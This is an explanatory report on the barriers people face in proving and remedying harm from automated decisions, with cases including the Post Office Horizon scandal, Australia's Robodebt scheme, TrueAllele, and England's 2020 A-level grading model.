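The Home Office's current staff instructions, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), still treat the voice evidence as reliable. Someone a tribunal clears can get six months' permission to stay, during which they must apply for another visa or leave. The Home Office also still contests individual cases, and took one November 2024 ruling to the Upper Tribunal.

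### When the score itself looks wrong

In Australia, software marked the speaking test itself. Louise Kennedy, an Irish veterinarian with two university degrees, failed the oral part of a computer-marked English test in 2017 when she applied for permanent residence. The Guardian reported that she scored 74 for fluency and needed 79. English is her first language, so anyone who spoke with her briefly could tell that the result was odd.

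She didn't need to prove who had spoken or what a test centre had done with a file. Her evidence was strong, but she could not get the score changed by pointing out that it was absurd. Pearson, the company behind the test, denied any fault in its scoring and said the visa required a very high standard. To prove the scoring wrong, she would have needed to know how the software measured fluency and how it scored other native speakers. A Brazilian vet with excellent English could have received the same mark and had no obvious reason to question it.

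### Evidence in the other side's hands

In each of these cases, the organisation that relied on the system, or the company that built it, had the records that might have shown a mistake. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe the resulting "Catch-22". A court will order a company to hand over records only if the claimant can explain why she needs them, which she often can't do without seeing them. Companies also argue that the records are trade secrets, that disclosure would expose other users' data or cost too much, or that a human made the decision anyway. UnitedHealth has made the last argument about nH Predict.

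American disputes over TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, show how hard it can be to overcome trade secrecy. Defendants whom the program linked to a crime wanted to inspect its source code, but Cen and colleagues found that courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings. In a 2015 California case, the court thought published descriptions of the method and existing studies were enough.

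A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021. The defence could point to FST, another DNA program that used the same general method. An inspection of FST's code had revealed that the program left out some of the data, which its documentation did not mention. Experts later showed that this could exaggerate the likelihood of guilt. The court also noted that TrueAllele's own developer had written six of the seven studies offered as proof of its reliability. But the defence knew about the fault in FST only because a court in an earlier case had ordered the disclosure of that program's code, and the first defendant to ask for such disclosure has no earlier example to cite.

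Even a claimant who obtains the records has to pay someone to interpret them. Experts on AI systems are scarce, many of them work for the companies that build the systems, and testing a large model can require expensive computing. The company may also have replaced the version that made the decision. Metcalf and others (2023) identify similar obstacles in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*: missing documentation, the rules on who may sue, and disputes over which expert evidence a court will admit. They propose requiring developers to publish assessments of a system's likely effects, so that people have something to challenge before they get to court.

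### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had worked properly. Parliament dropped this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it a waste of effort as computers became common. That is reasonable for a till receipt that nobody disputes, but when the software is at fault, the defendant has to produce evidence of the fault, which the other side usually holds.

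The Post Office prosecuted more than 700 branch managers, many of them on the evidence of Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting. The managers could not see the logs where engineers recorded known faults. Some pleaded guilty to avoid prison, and many paid the supposed shortfalls from their own savings.

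In 2019 more than 500 of them won a group case in the High Court, where the judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls many times. They settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in 2024.

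Mr Varkey's lawyers compared the TOEIC evidence with Horizon. The Upper Tribunal rejected the comparison because nobody had found bugs that made ETS's systems link recordings to the wrong candidates. That means little unless someone independent has been able to look for such bugs, and for years the Post Office could have said the same about Horizon. The rest of the evidence gave the tribunal a better argument, because films, confessions and convictions showed that many TOEIC candidates had cheated, while the Post Office had no comparable reason to believe that hundreds of its branch managers were stealing.

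The Ministry of Justice did not begin a call for evidence on the presumption until January 2025, five years after the Horizon judgment. Requiring prosecutors to prove the reliability of every text message and breathalyser would bring back the problem the Law Commission wanted to solve. A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by Paul Marshall has proposed a middle course, in which the party relying on the software would first disclose the software's known bugs and any audits. That party would then have to show that any problem these revealed did not affect the case.

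### Whether access to evidence wins cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries and recorded how much evidence the challengers had obtained. Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Success meant a judgment, court order or formal finding against the defendant, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

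Stewart warns against concluding that access raises a challenger's chance of winning from 9% to 93%. Suppose that people with strong cases win 93% of the time whether or not they see the records, that people with weak cases nearly always lose, and that judges order disclosure only in strong cases. The figures would look much the same even if access made no difference. The order of events has a similar effect, because when a judge throws out a weak claim before anyone has to hand over records, it counts as a case without access.

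The collection is also limited to disputes that reached a court, regulator or formal complaints procedure. Among regulators' actions, Stewart included agreed orders, large settlements and formal findings, but not investigations that came to nothing. These limits may explain why challengers won as many as 85% of all finished cases. Another 17 cases without access were still under way, compared with 11 that had ended, so the 9% figure could change a lot.

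One person classified all the cases. When he reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer on access in 47, but this shows only that his own judgments were consistent. Some classifications are debatable. Stewart uses the case of Eric Loomis to illustrate failure without access. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Loomis after seeing a secret algorithm's estimate of his risk of reoffending. But Cen and colleagues point out that Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and criminal record that went into them, which another researcher might have counted as partial access.

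In the data, challengers with partial access won 56 of 58 finished cases, and those with full access won 45 of 51. All six defeats with full access involved online platforms, which the US law Section 230 protects from many claims, however good the evidence is. There is no sign that challengers needed the source code to win. A US regulator could show from the results alone that the tutoring company iTutorGroup's hiring software rejected older applicants, and the company paid $365,000.

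Stewart therefore proposes letting people submit altered versions of their own case to see whether the decision changes. A rejected applicant could, for example, change only her age. This would work well for hiring or credit software and protect the company's code. It would have helped the TOEIC students less, because their dispute was about which recording was theirs.

### When a record makes an error easier to prove

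Software can be easier to check than a person. An official who rejects a visa application because she dislikes the applicant's accent may not admit it, even to herself. Nobody can make her decide the same case again with a different accent, whereas a program can process the same application a thousand times. Stewart notes that an exact score and threshold allow precise tests that human judgement seldom allows, although a human can answer questions under oath.

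*Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026), from England's exams regulator, Ofqual, describes a fault in the automatic marking of the IELTS English test. For two years, the fault attached the wrong answer keys to some questions and marked some correct answers as wrong. Cambridge English discovered it in September 2025, after repairing its error monitoring. Because it had the candidates' answers, it could mark them again, with a precision no examiner could have matched in reconstructing two years of spoken interviews. It found that across nearly 7.8 million tests, 62,794 people had received a wrong result. For most of those whose overall grade changed, the new grade was half a band higher.

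But the operator itself found the error and had the data to correct it. A candidate who received 6.5 instead of 7 would probably have thought she'd had a bad day. Even after Cambridge English wrote to everyone affected, only 270 complaints arrived. Automated decisions are easier to test for whoever holds the records, so the affected person benefits only if the operator is honest or a court or regulator can make it share the records. The records also have to exist. ETS had kept the voice recordings but could not supply the time and location stamps that might have settled whose voices they were.

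### Europe's new liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have dealt with this problem. A court could have ordered the developer or operator of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence to someone with a plausible claim for damages. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the breach had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

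A revised product liability directive remains, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. She must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive helps her in two ways.

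First, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Second, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The court then presumes that point, and the manufacturer has to disprove it. A patient whose insulin pump gave the wrong dose could benefit greatly from both rules.

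Most people in the TOEIC students' position could not use the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If a European government cancelled a student's visa because of a false voice match, she could use the directive against the software's maker only if the experience had made her ill or caused another listed kind of damage. For her course fees, her lost job and the accusation of fraud, she would have to rely on other laws, and under most of them she would have to prove the mistake herself.

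## Why separate complaints do not add up to a case against the system

Suppose a fault in a phone company's billing software overcharges 500,000 customers by $30 each. The company has taken $15 million, enough to justify a large lawsuit, but no single customer has a reason to sue, because the court fee alone could exceed $30. Refunding the few customers who complain would put little pressure on the company, just as rare appeals put little pressure on insurers.

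Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, wrote in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". He was explaining why courts should allow group claims over small sums, since the realistic alternative is no lawsuit at all.

In a group claim, one set of lawyers proves the fault once for everybody. If fees and costs take a third of the $15 million, each customer still gets $20 for almost no effort, and the company loses everything it gained. That result depends on including everyone affected unless they opt out, as most US class actions for money do. In an opt-in claim, such as the age claim against Workday, people have to sign up, and few would bother for $30. If 2% did, the claim would be worth $300,000, which might not cover the lawyers' fees.

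### What blocks group claims

People who sue as a group must first persuade the court that their cases are alike enough for one trial to answer the main questions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women, largely because local managers had discretion over pay and promotion. If one program had ranked all the women by the same rule, their claims would have had the shared basis they lacked. But an operator can reply that its software only gave advice and that different people made the decisions. Human review may protect individuals from a faulty system, but it also makes it harder for them to challenge the system as a group.

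Contracts are a second obstacle, because many companies require customers and employees to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. Vincent and Liza Concepcion tried to bring a class action after AT&T charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. California's courts generally refused to enforce bans on class actions in consumer contracts when the sums were small. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode this rule, and in 2018 it upheld similar terms in employment contracts.

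Under AT&T's terms, a customer who won more from the arbitrator than the company's last offer would receive at least $7,500, so a determined customer could do better alone than in a class action. The terms didn't help customers who never noticed the charge. Some law firms have responded to arbitration clauses by filing thousands of claims at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, which meant over $9 million in fees before an arbitrator had decided any of the cases. This works when each claim is large enough for a law firm to find the claimants and sign them up, and a $30 claim is too small.

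Federal courts in the United States also require a concrete injury. The credit bureau TransUnion sold lenders an alert that compared a customer's first and last name with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. It did not check any other details, such as date of birth. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his name matched. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to a business. The Court held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

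It makes sense that an insult nobody reads does no damage, but TransUnion may have sent out some of the 6,332 reports outside the seven months that the evidence covered. Someone with a false score would also struggle to prove injury if she couldn't find out who saw it. State courts can set their own rules on injury, so some of these claims may survive there.

Hakkarainen (2021), in *Naming something collective does not make it so*, argues that European court procedure assumes an individual with an individual grievance, although algorithms sort people into groups. Some of these groups have no name in discrimination law. In one of her examples, a Finnish lender's software refused a man credit because of a combination of features, including his gender, age and place of residence. Finland's equality tribunal found this unlawful and ordered the lender to stop. The order protected future applicants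 but did not compensate people the lender had already refused.

The consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd tried to sue Google on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users, alleging that it had tracked their browsing without consent. The UK Supreme Court blocked the claim in 2021 because he had not tried to prove what damage each user had suffered. Since June 2023, an EU directive has required member states to let approved organisations seek compensation for groups of consumers, including under data protection law. The directive doesn't cover discrimination at work.

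European law sometimes lets an organisation sue without waiting for individuals to do so. Trade unions brought the case in which a Bologna court ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo in December 2020. As Hakkarainen explains, Deliveroo's algorithm gave the best shifts to its highest-ranked riders and lowered a rider's rank for absence regardless of the reason, so it treated sick riders the same as unreliable ones.

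### Harms that appear only in statistics

The overcharged phone customers could find the $30 on their bills, but discrimination often can't be seen in any one case. Suppose a bank receives loan applications from 10,000 men and 10,000 women who are equally likely to repay. Its software approves 6,000 of the men and 5,400 of the women. If the women should have been approved at the same rate as the men, the software wrongly denied loans to 600 women.

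The bank refused 4,600 women, so each has about a 13% chance of being one of the 600 harmed by the software. A civil court usually asks whether the software more likely than not caused the loss. If a court judged the claims one at a time on these figures, all 4,600 women would lose, although the software certainly harmed 600 of them. A group claim could establish the total loss and divide the compensation among the women. Someone would still have to notice the gap in approval rates, and the four-fifths rule of thumb would not flag it because the women's rate is 90% of the men's.

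Other harms have no identifiable victims, even in principle. If a platform's algorithm shows a job advert to men slightly more often, every woman in the city has a slightly lower chance of seeing it, but nobody can say which of them would have applied and got the job. Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, argues that such harms accumulate because each is too small to attract attention. A hundred unauthorised collections of personal data, for example, may together reveal a great deal about someone even if each reveals little. The argument is convincing for data, where it is easy to see how the pieces combine, but weaker for some of her larger examples, such as the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, where algorithms were at most one cause among many.

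### Public enforcement

A public agency can avoid many of these obstacles. It doesn't need to have suffered an injury, and it can order a company to change a system without first working out who lost what. Agreements between a company and its workers don't bind the agency either, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2002 in a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination.

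Agencies brought only four of the 15 US actions over algorithmic discrimination that Chien and colleagues analysed. Three of the four ended in settlements, and the fourth, the Apple Card investigation, cleared the bank. Private groups also filed complaints with federal agencies in two other cases, both still pending in May 2025. By then, seven of the 15 actions had settled. No central register of such actions exists, so these 15 can't show how often agencies act.

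Some of the settlements protected many more people than those who complained. Rite Aid had to stop using facial recognition for five years, which protected everyone who might shop there. Private claimants can win changes too. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent over software that scored rental applicants, and the company agreed to pay $2.28 million and change how it treated people with housing vouchers. Meta's penalty over housing adverts was the maximum the law allowed, but is probably too small to deter a company of its size.

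A legal duty to publish data can make group harms visible. US mortgage lenders must report lending data, and a federal regulator used the figures to study racial gaps at credit unions. Applicants who later sued Navy Federal Credit Union cited that research. Chien and colleagues note that in most other industries, missing data on race make it harder to show a court who belongs in a class.

The federal government has withdrawn from much of this work since 2025. In April of that year President Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which need no proof of intent. The EEOC decided to close its pending complaints of this kind by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Supporters argue that such rules push employers to hire by racial quota to avoid being sued. But software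 seldom leaves evidence that anyone meant to discriminate, so the government is giving up the legal theory that fits most algorithmic cases.

Employment law hasn't changed, and private claimants such as Mobley can still use it. Some states also continue to take enforcement action. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly over allegations that its automated lending models disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants. Elsewhere, enforcement depends more on individuals, who face obstacles that public agencies avoid.

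### How Robodebt created debts

Public enforcement is weaker when the operator is a government department. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a largely automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. If the result was higher than the income she had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked her to prove that her report was right. If she didn't, it demanded money back.

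Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year and then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have qualified for only A$50, so the system calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 each time. Over 13 fortnights, the calculated debt is A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

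The mistakes don't cancel out over the year, because averaging overstates Mia's income only while she is out of work and receiving benefits. It understates her income while she has a job, but she receives no benefit then that could be corrected in her favour. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake by averaging income over each quarter, but averaging over a whole year can affect far more people.

The department had good reason to know this before it began. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand, according to a government summary of the later Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A difference could be small or in the claimant's favour, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of the people owed nothing. Also in 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was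 responsible for benefits policy, advised that such debts might not comply with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

Claimants had to disprove the debts, some of which dated back to 2010. For periods of the scheme, letters had no phone number and did not explain how the debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Someone who had moved house, or whose old employer had closed, might no longer have payslips. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of the people the department tried to contact did not respond. The department had expected far more replies, and its method assigned debts to people who did not reply.

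The department reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Public debate about that rate missed that many of the debts in the 80% could also have been false, since a person who never replied could receive a debt based on averaged income.

### Hundreds of rulings that left the system running

Some people did appeal, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, often agreed with them. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found 431 cases in which, because the department had used averaging, the tribunal was not satisfied that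 a debt was accurate. In another 114 the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that might have ruled it out.

The department could comply with each ruling and keep using the method. The tribunal heard first-level cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal would have led to a public second-level decision, but the department did not appeal Carney's rulings. The next claimant therefore had to make the same argument again, usually without knowing that anyone had won with it. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted she had never read the March 2017 decision.

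The tribunal made only 545 decisions on averaging. IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) reports that the government eventually repaid 381,000 people about A$746 million and wrote off about A$1.75 billion in debts. That is roughly one decision for every 700 people repaid, so the department could keep losing cases at that rate indefinitely.

Other checks failed as well. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, after officials misled the investigation about the 2014 legal advice. In August 2018 a law firm advised the Department of Social Services that the method was not permissible, but the department left the advice in draft and did not act on it.

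Complaining in public was also risky. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Staff saw the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, without result.

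### The test case and the settlements

Lawyers then tried to get a ruling that would apply to more than one debt. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged hers in the Federal Court in early 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated the debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had seized. The department dropped her debt as well, but the case continued because she was also claiming interest on the refund. In September 2019 the government's top lawyer advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded, and the court declared Amato's debt invalid.

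That month, the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money it had collected, and it settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation.

After a change of government, a Royal Commission with the power to demand documents and question ministers investigated the scheme. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on benefits, and that departments track them, so that future rulings would not go unnoticed. The Australian Government says it accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

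The commission's evidence also reopened the compensation case. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that lawyers successfully appealed the earlier agreement, which had not considered what the commission uncovered. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. By then the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Parliament has since exempted the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*; OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the class action's funder has appealed over its own share.

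Even this settlement did not reach everyone. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports more than 500,000 victims, about four times the number of registered claimants. Some of the victims who did not register may not have qualified. The earlier refunds reached three times as many people as the new compensation, probably in part because the department already knew whose money it had taken.

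Few individuals have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found in 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions to its investigators could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

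### Settling cases without fixing the system

A private company can end a case in much the same way, and pay the claimant to keep quiet. Suppose a lender's software has wrongly refused 10,000 people, at a cost of $2,000 each. Twenty of them sue, and the lender offers each $10,000 in return for confidentiality. Each claimant has little reason to refuse, since the offer is five times her loss. The lender pays $200,000 instead of the $20 million it would take to compensate everyone, and the other 9,980 people never hear about the fault.

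The legal scholar Marc Galanter described a related advantage in his 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. An organisation that is often in court can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so published rulings gradually favour it more. A claimant who will sue only once has no reason to care about the next ruling. A company's record of court victories can therefore be misleading if it has settled its weakest cases, and the public usually can't tell how many it settled.

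Complaints can also fail to expose a fault even when nobody is hiding it. Suppose an online benefits form asks for weekly pay but treats the answer as monthly. Of the 400 people who phone about it, staff record 250 as having entered the wrong amount, 100 as missing documents and 50 as general enquiries. Each entry looks reasonable to the person who made it, but the manager's report shows no complaints about the software. The Post Office's helpline similarly told some branch managers that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. If the benefits staff also recorded which screen each caller had been using, the manager would be able to see the pattern even if every caller blamed herself.

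### When settlement is reasonable

Settlements also have advantages for the person harmed. She gets money within months, while the Michigan claimants waited more than eight years. She avoids the risk of losing and the legal costs, which can consume most of an award. She may also want to keep details out of a public judgment, for example if her insurer mishandled her psychiatric treatment. It would be unfair to expect her to give all this up for the benefit of strangers. If the operator's mistake was a one-off, such as a mistyped date of birth, a private settlement leaves nobody else worse off.

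The defence fails when the same fault is still affecting other people, especially if the operator knows about it. Settling quickly can also hurt the claimants. The first Robodebt settlement came before the claimants had seen the documents that later justified a much larger one.

A settlement can protect the claimant without hiding what went wrong. SafeRent's public settlement changed how its software would treat later applicants. California law goes further for workplace discrimination claims that have reached a court or government agency. A settlement of such a claim cannot stop people from discussing the facts of the case, though the parties can keep the amount secret and the claimant can ask to keep her name out of it. A similar rule for automated decisions would let a claimant take the money and still allow the next person to learn what went wrong.

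## When harm surfaced quickly: exam grades and chatbots

If the barriers described so far explain why harm from automated decisions stays hidden, harm should surface quickly where those barriers are low. A-level grades in England offer a good test. Pupils usually take these exams at 18, and universities make offers that depend on the results. In August 2020 most A-level students received at least one grade that a statistical model had lowered from the one their teachers submitted. Ofqual, the exams regulator, withdrew the model's grades four days later.

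### How the model set grades

The government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary told Ofqual to award grades anyway and to keep national results roughly in line with earlier years. For each subject, schools submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got, and ranked their pupils from strongest to weakest.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades. The predictions were generous and would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day.

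For larger classes, which included most of the pupils, the model therefore kept the teachers' ranking and ignored their grades. It first calculated what share of a school's pupils should get each grade or better:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- *c* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in the subject over the previous three years.
- *p* is the share who would have done so if those past pupils had performed like pupils across the country with similar GCSE results (GCSEs are the exams taken at 16).
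- *q* is the same prediction for this year's pupils.
- *r* is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could match to them, using the lower of the past and current figures.

If this year's pupils had the same GCSE results as earlier pupils, *q* equals *p* and the school gets its old results again. If their GCSE results were better, the school's results go up.

Ofqual's report works through a school with 35 pupils, where *r* is 0.89. For grade A, the formula gives 19.1 + 0.89 × (22.5 − 18.8) = 22.4%. That is 7.8 pupils, which rounds to 8. (Ofqual's own working misprints two figures for this grade, but the error doesn't change anyone's result.)

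| Grade | c (%) | p (%) | q (%) | P (%) | Pupils with this grade or better | Ranks that get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 3 | 1–3 |
| A | 19.1 | 18.8 | 22.5 | 22.4 | 8 | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7 | 38.3 | 43.7 | 47.5 | 17 | 9–17 |
| C | 74.2 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 79.1 | 28 | 18–28 |
| D | 88.8 | 84.1 | 88.0 | 92.3 | 32 | 29–32 |
| E | 95.5 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 34 | 33–34 |
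| U (fail) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 35 | 35 |

The pupil ranked last fails, even if her teacher predicted a C. Four of the school's 89 past pupils had failed, so the formula produces about one failure this year, whether or not this year's weakest pupil is as weak as those four were. Finally, Ofqual adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

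A brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results had a similar problem, because the school might have no A* to give her. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, later told parliament that this affected about 0.2% of grades. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, he said Ofqual had known about the problem beforehand but could not tell which grades to change, so it relied on appeals to correct them.

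Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results don't reliably predict the grades of a few new pupils. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's number of pupils and the total for the past years, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. Ofqual used the teachers' grades when this mean was below 5, the formula alone when it was above 15, and a mix of the two in between. A class of 8 with 24 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades got 30% of the weight. In Latin, 72% of schools had a mean below 5, compared with 9% in maths.

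### Why it took only four days

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) implies that about 184,000 of the 274,566 students, or 67%, had at least one grade lowered. These figures aren't error rates, because even a perfect forecast of the exam results would have lowered many of the teachers' grades, and nobody can know what a particular student would have got in an exam that never happened.

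Students received their grades on 13 August. The next day, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked for a formal review. On 17 August Taylor (2020), the chair of Ofqual, apologised and announced that students would get the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

Everyone had learned of the decision on the same day. On average, roughly 350 students in each of England's 533 parliamentary constituencies had their grades lowered, so every MP could expect to hear from angry families. The education secretary had ordered the system and could not easily blame anyone else for it.

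Students could also compare their results with their marks in practice exams, and many knew what grades their teachers had predicted for their university applications. Ofqual's *Letter to students* (2020) explained before results day that schools were forbidden to reveal the grades they had submitted. But the schools had the full list, so a head teacher could compare the submitted grades with the results and see within an hour that a whole class had gone down, whereas a rejected job applicant never sees the other applications.

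The stakes were immediate too, because universities were deciding that day whether to confirm places. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation notes that the media focused on students whose results were far below their predictions. It considers concerns about these results predictable, and says that regulators had done little human review of individual results before releasing them.

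Another likely reason for the speed is that the remedy was easy. The exam boards already had the teachers' grades on file, whereas correcting Robodebt meant refunding hundreds of millions of dollars. The education secretary did not have to decide which students had been wronged. In *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, Williamson (2020) said that the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

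Taylor has a different explanation. He told parliament that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students would not accept a lower grade without the chance to sit an exam. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and also had to return to the schools' grades, which supports his explanation. If he is right, the speed of the withdrawal is evidence of how unfair the process felt, but only weak evidence of how many grades were wrong.

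### What the protests did not reveal

The reversal created unfairness that hardly anyone could see. Afterwards, 97.8% of final A-level grades were the ones teachers had submitted. A student whose teacher had predicted strictly was now competing with students whose teachers had predicted generously, and she had no way of finding out. Students applying the following year would also compete against people with inflated grades.

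The treatment of small classes favoured private schools, which have more of them. About 8% of private schools' A-level entries were in classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, which are mostly large and publicly funded. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above was 5.4 percentage points higher than in 2019 at private schools and 0.2 points higher at sixth-form colleges. A student at a sixth-form college couldn't have discovered this difference from her own results.

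The protests led to the withdrawal of a model that many people thought favoured the privileged, but withdrawing it made the gap larger. With the final grades, the increase was 17.1 points at private schools and 9.7 points at sixth-form colleges.

### The International Baccalaureate

The International Baccalaureate (IB), a school diploma taught in many countries, also replaced its 2020 exams with a model. Times Higher Education's *Controversy erupts over final International Baccalaureate results* (2020) reports that nearly 175,000 students received results and that many scored far below their predictions. According to the IB's *Awarding May 2020 results further information* (2020), the method included a factor that was the same for all students taking a given subject at a given school. This factor drew on how accurate the school's past predictions had been and whether its students usually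 did better in exams or in coursework.

These students could compare their grades with predictions, had university places at risk and all received their results on the same day, but correction took longer. The AI Incident Database, which lists only one report on the case, dates the incident to 6 July. In Norway, graduates and parents wrote to the government, which on 16 July asked the International Baccalaureate for an explanation (Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research, *Request for information regarding the assessment and awarding model*, 2020). On 8 August Norway's data protection authority issued a draft order to redo the grades (O'Hare and Amparbeng, *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*). By 28 August the International Baccalaureate had adjusted some results and promised that nobody's grade would fall (Mishcon de Reya, *Will ICO have to investigate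 the International Baccalaureate algorithm?*, 2020).

The delay fits the idea that political access matters. IB students were scattered across the world, and their grades came from a private organisation that answered to no single government. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* notes that the organisation also declined to publish its model. Review by a regulator seems to have made little difference, since the organisation had apparently submitted its model to Ofqual before using it, according to the blog post *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020).

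A correction in late August came too late for some students. A parents' representative described a student who had lost a scholarship offer in chemical engineering, according to Tes' *Legal challenge possible over IB results*.

### A marking fault found by a teacher

In 2025, software wrongly scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state school tests, or one in 540. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the fault affected 145 school districts. The state said this averaged one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten.

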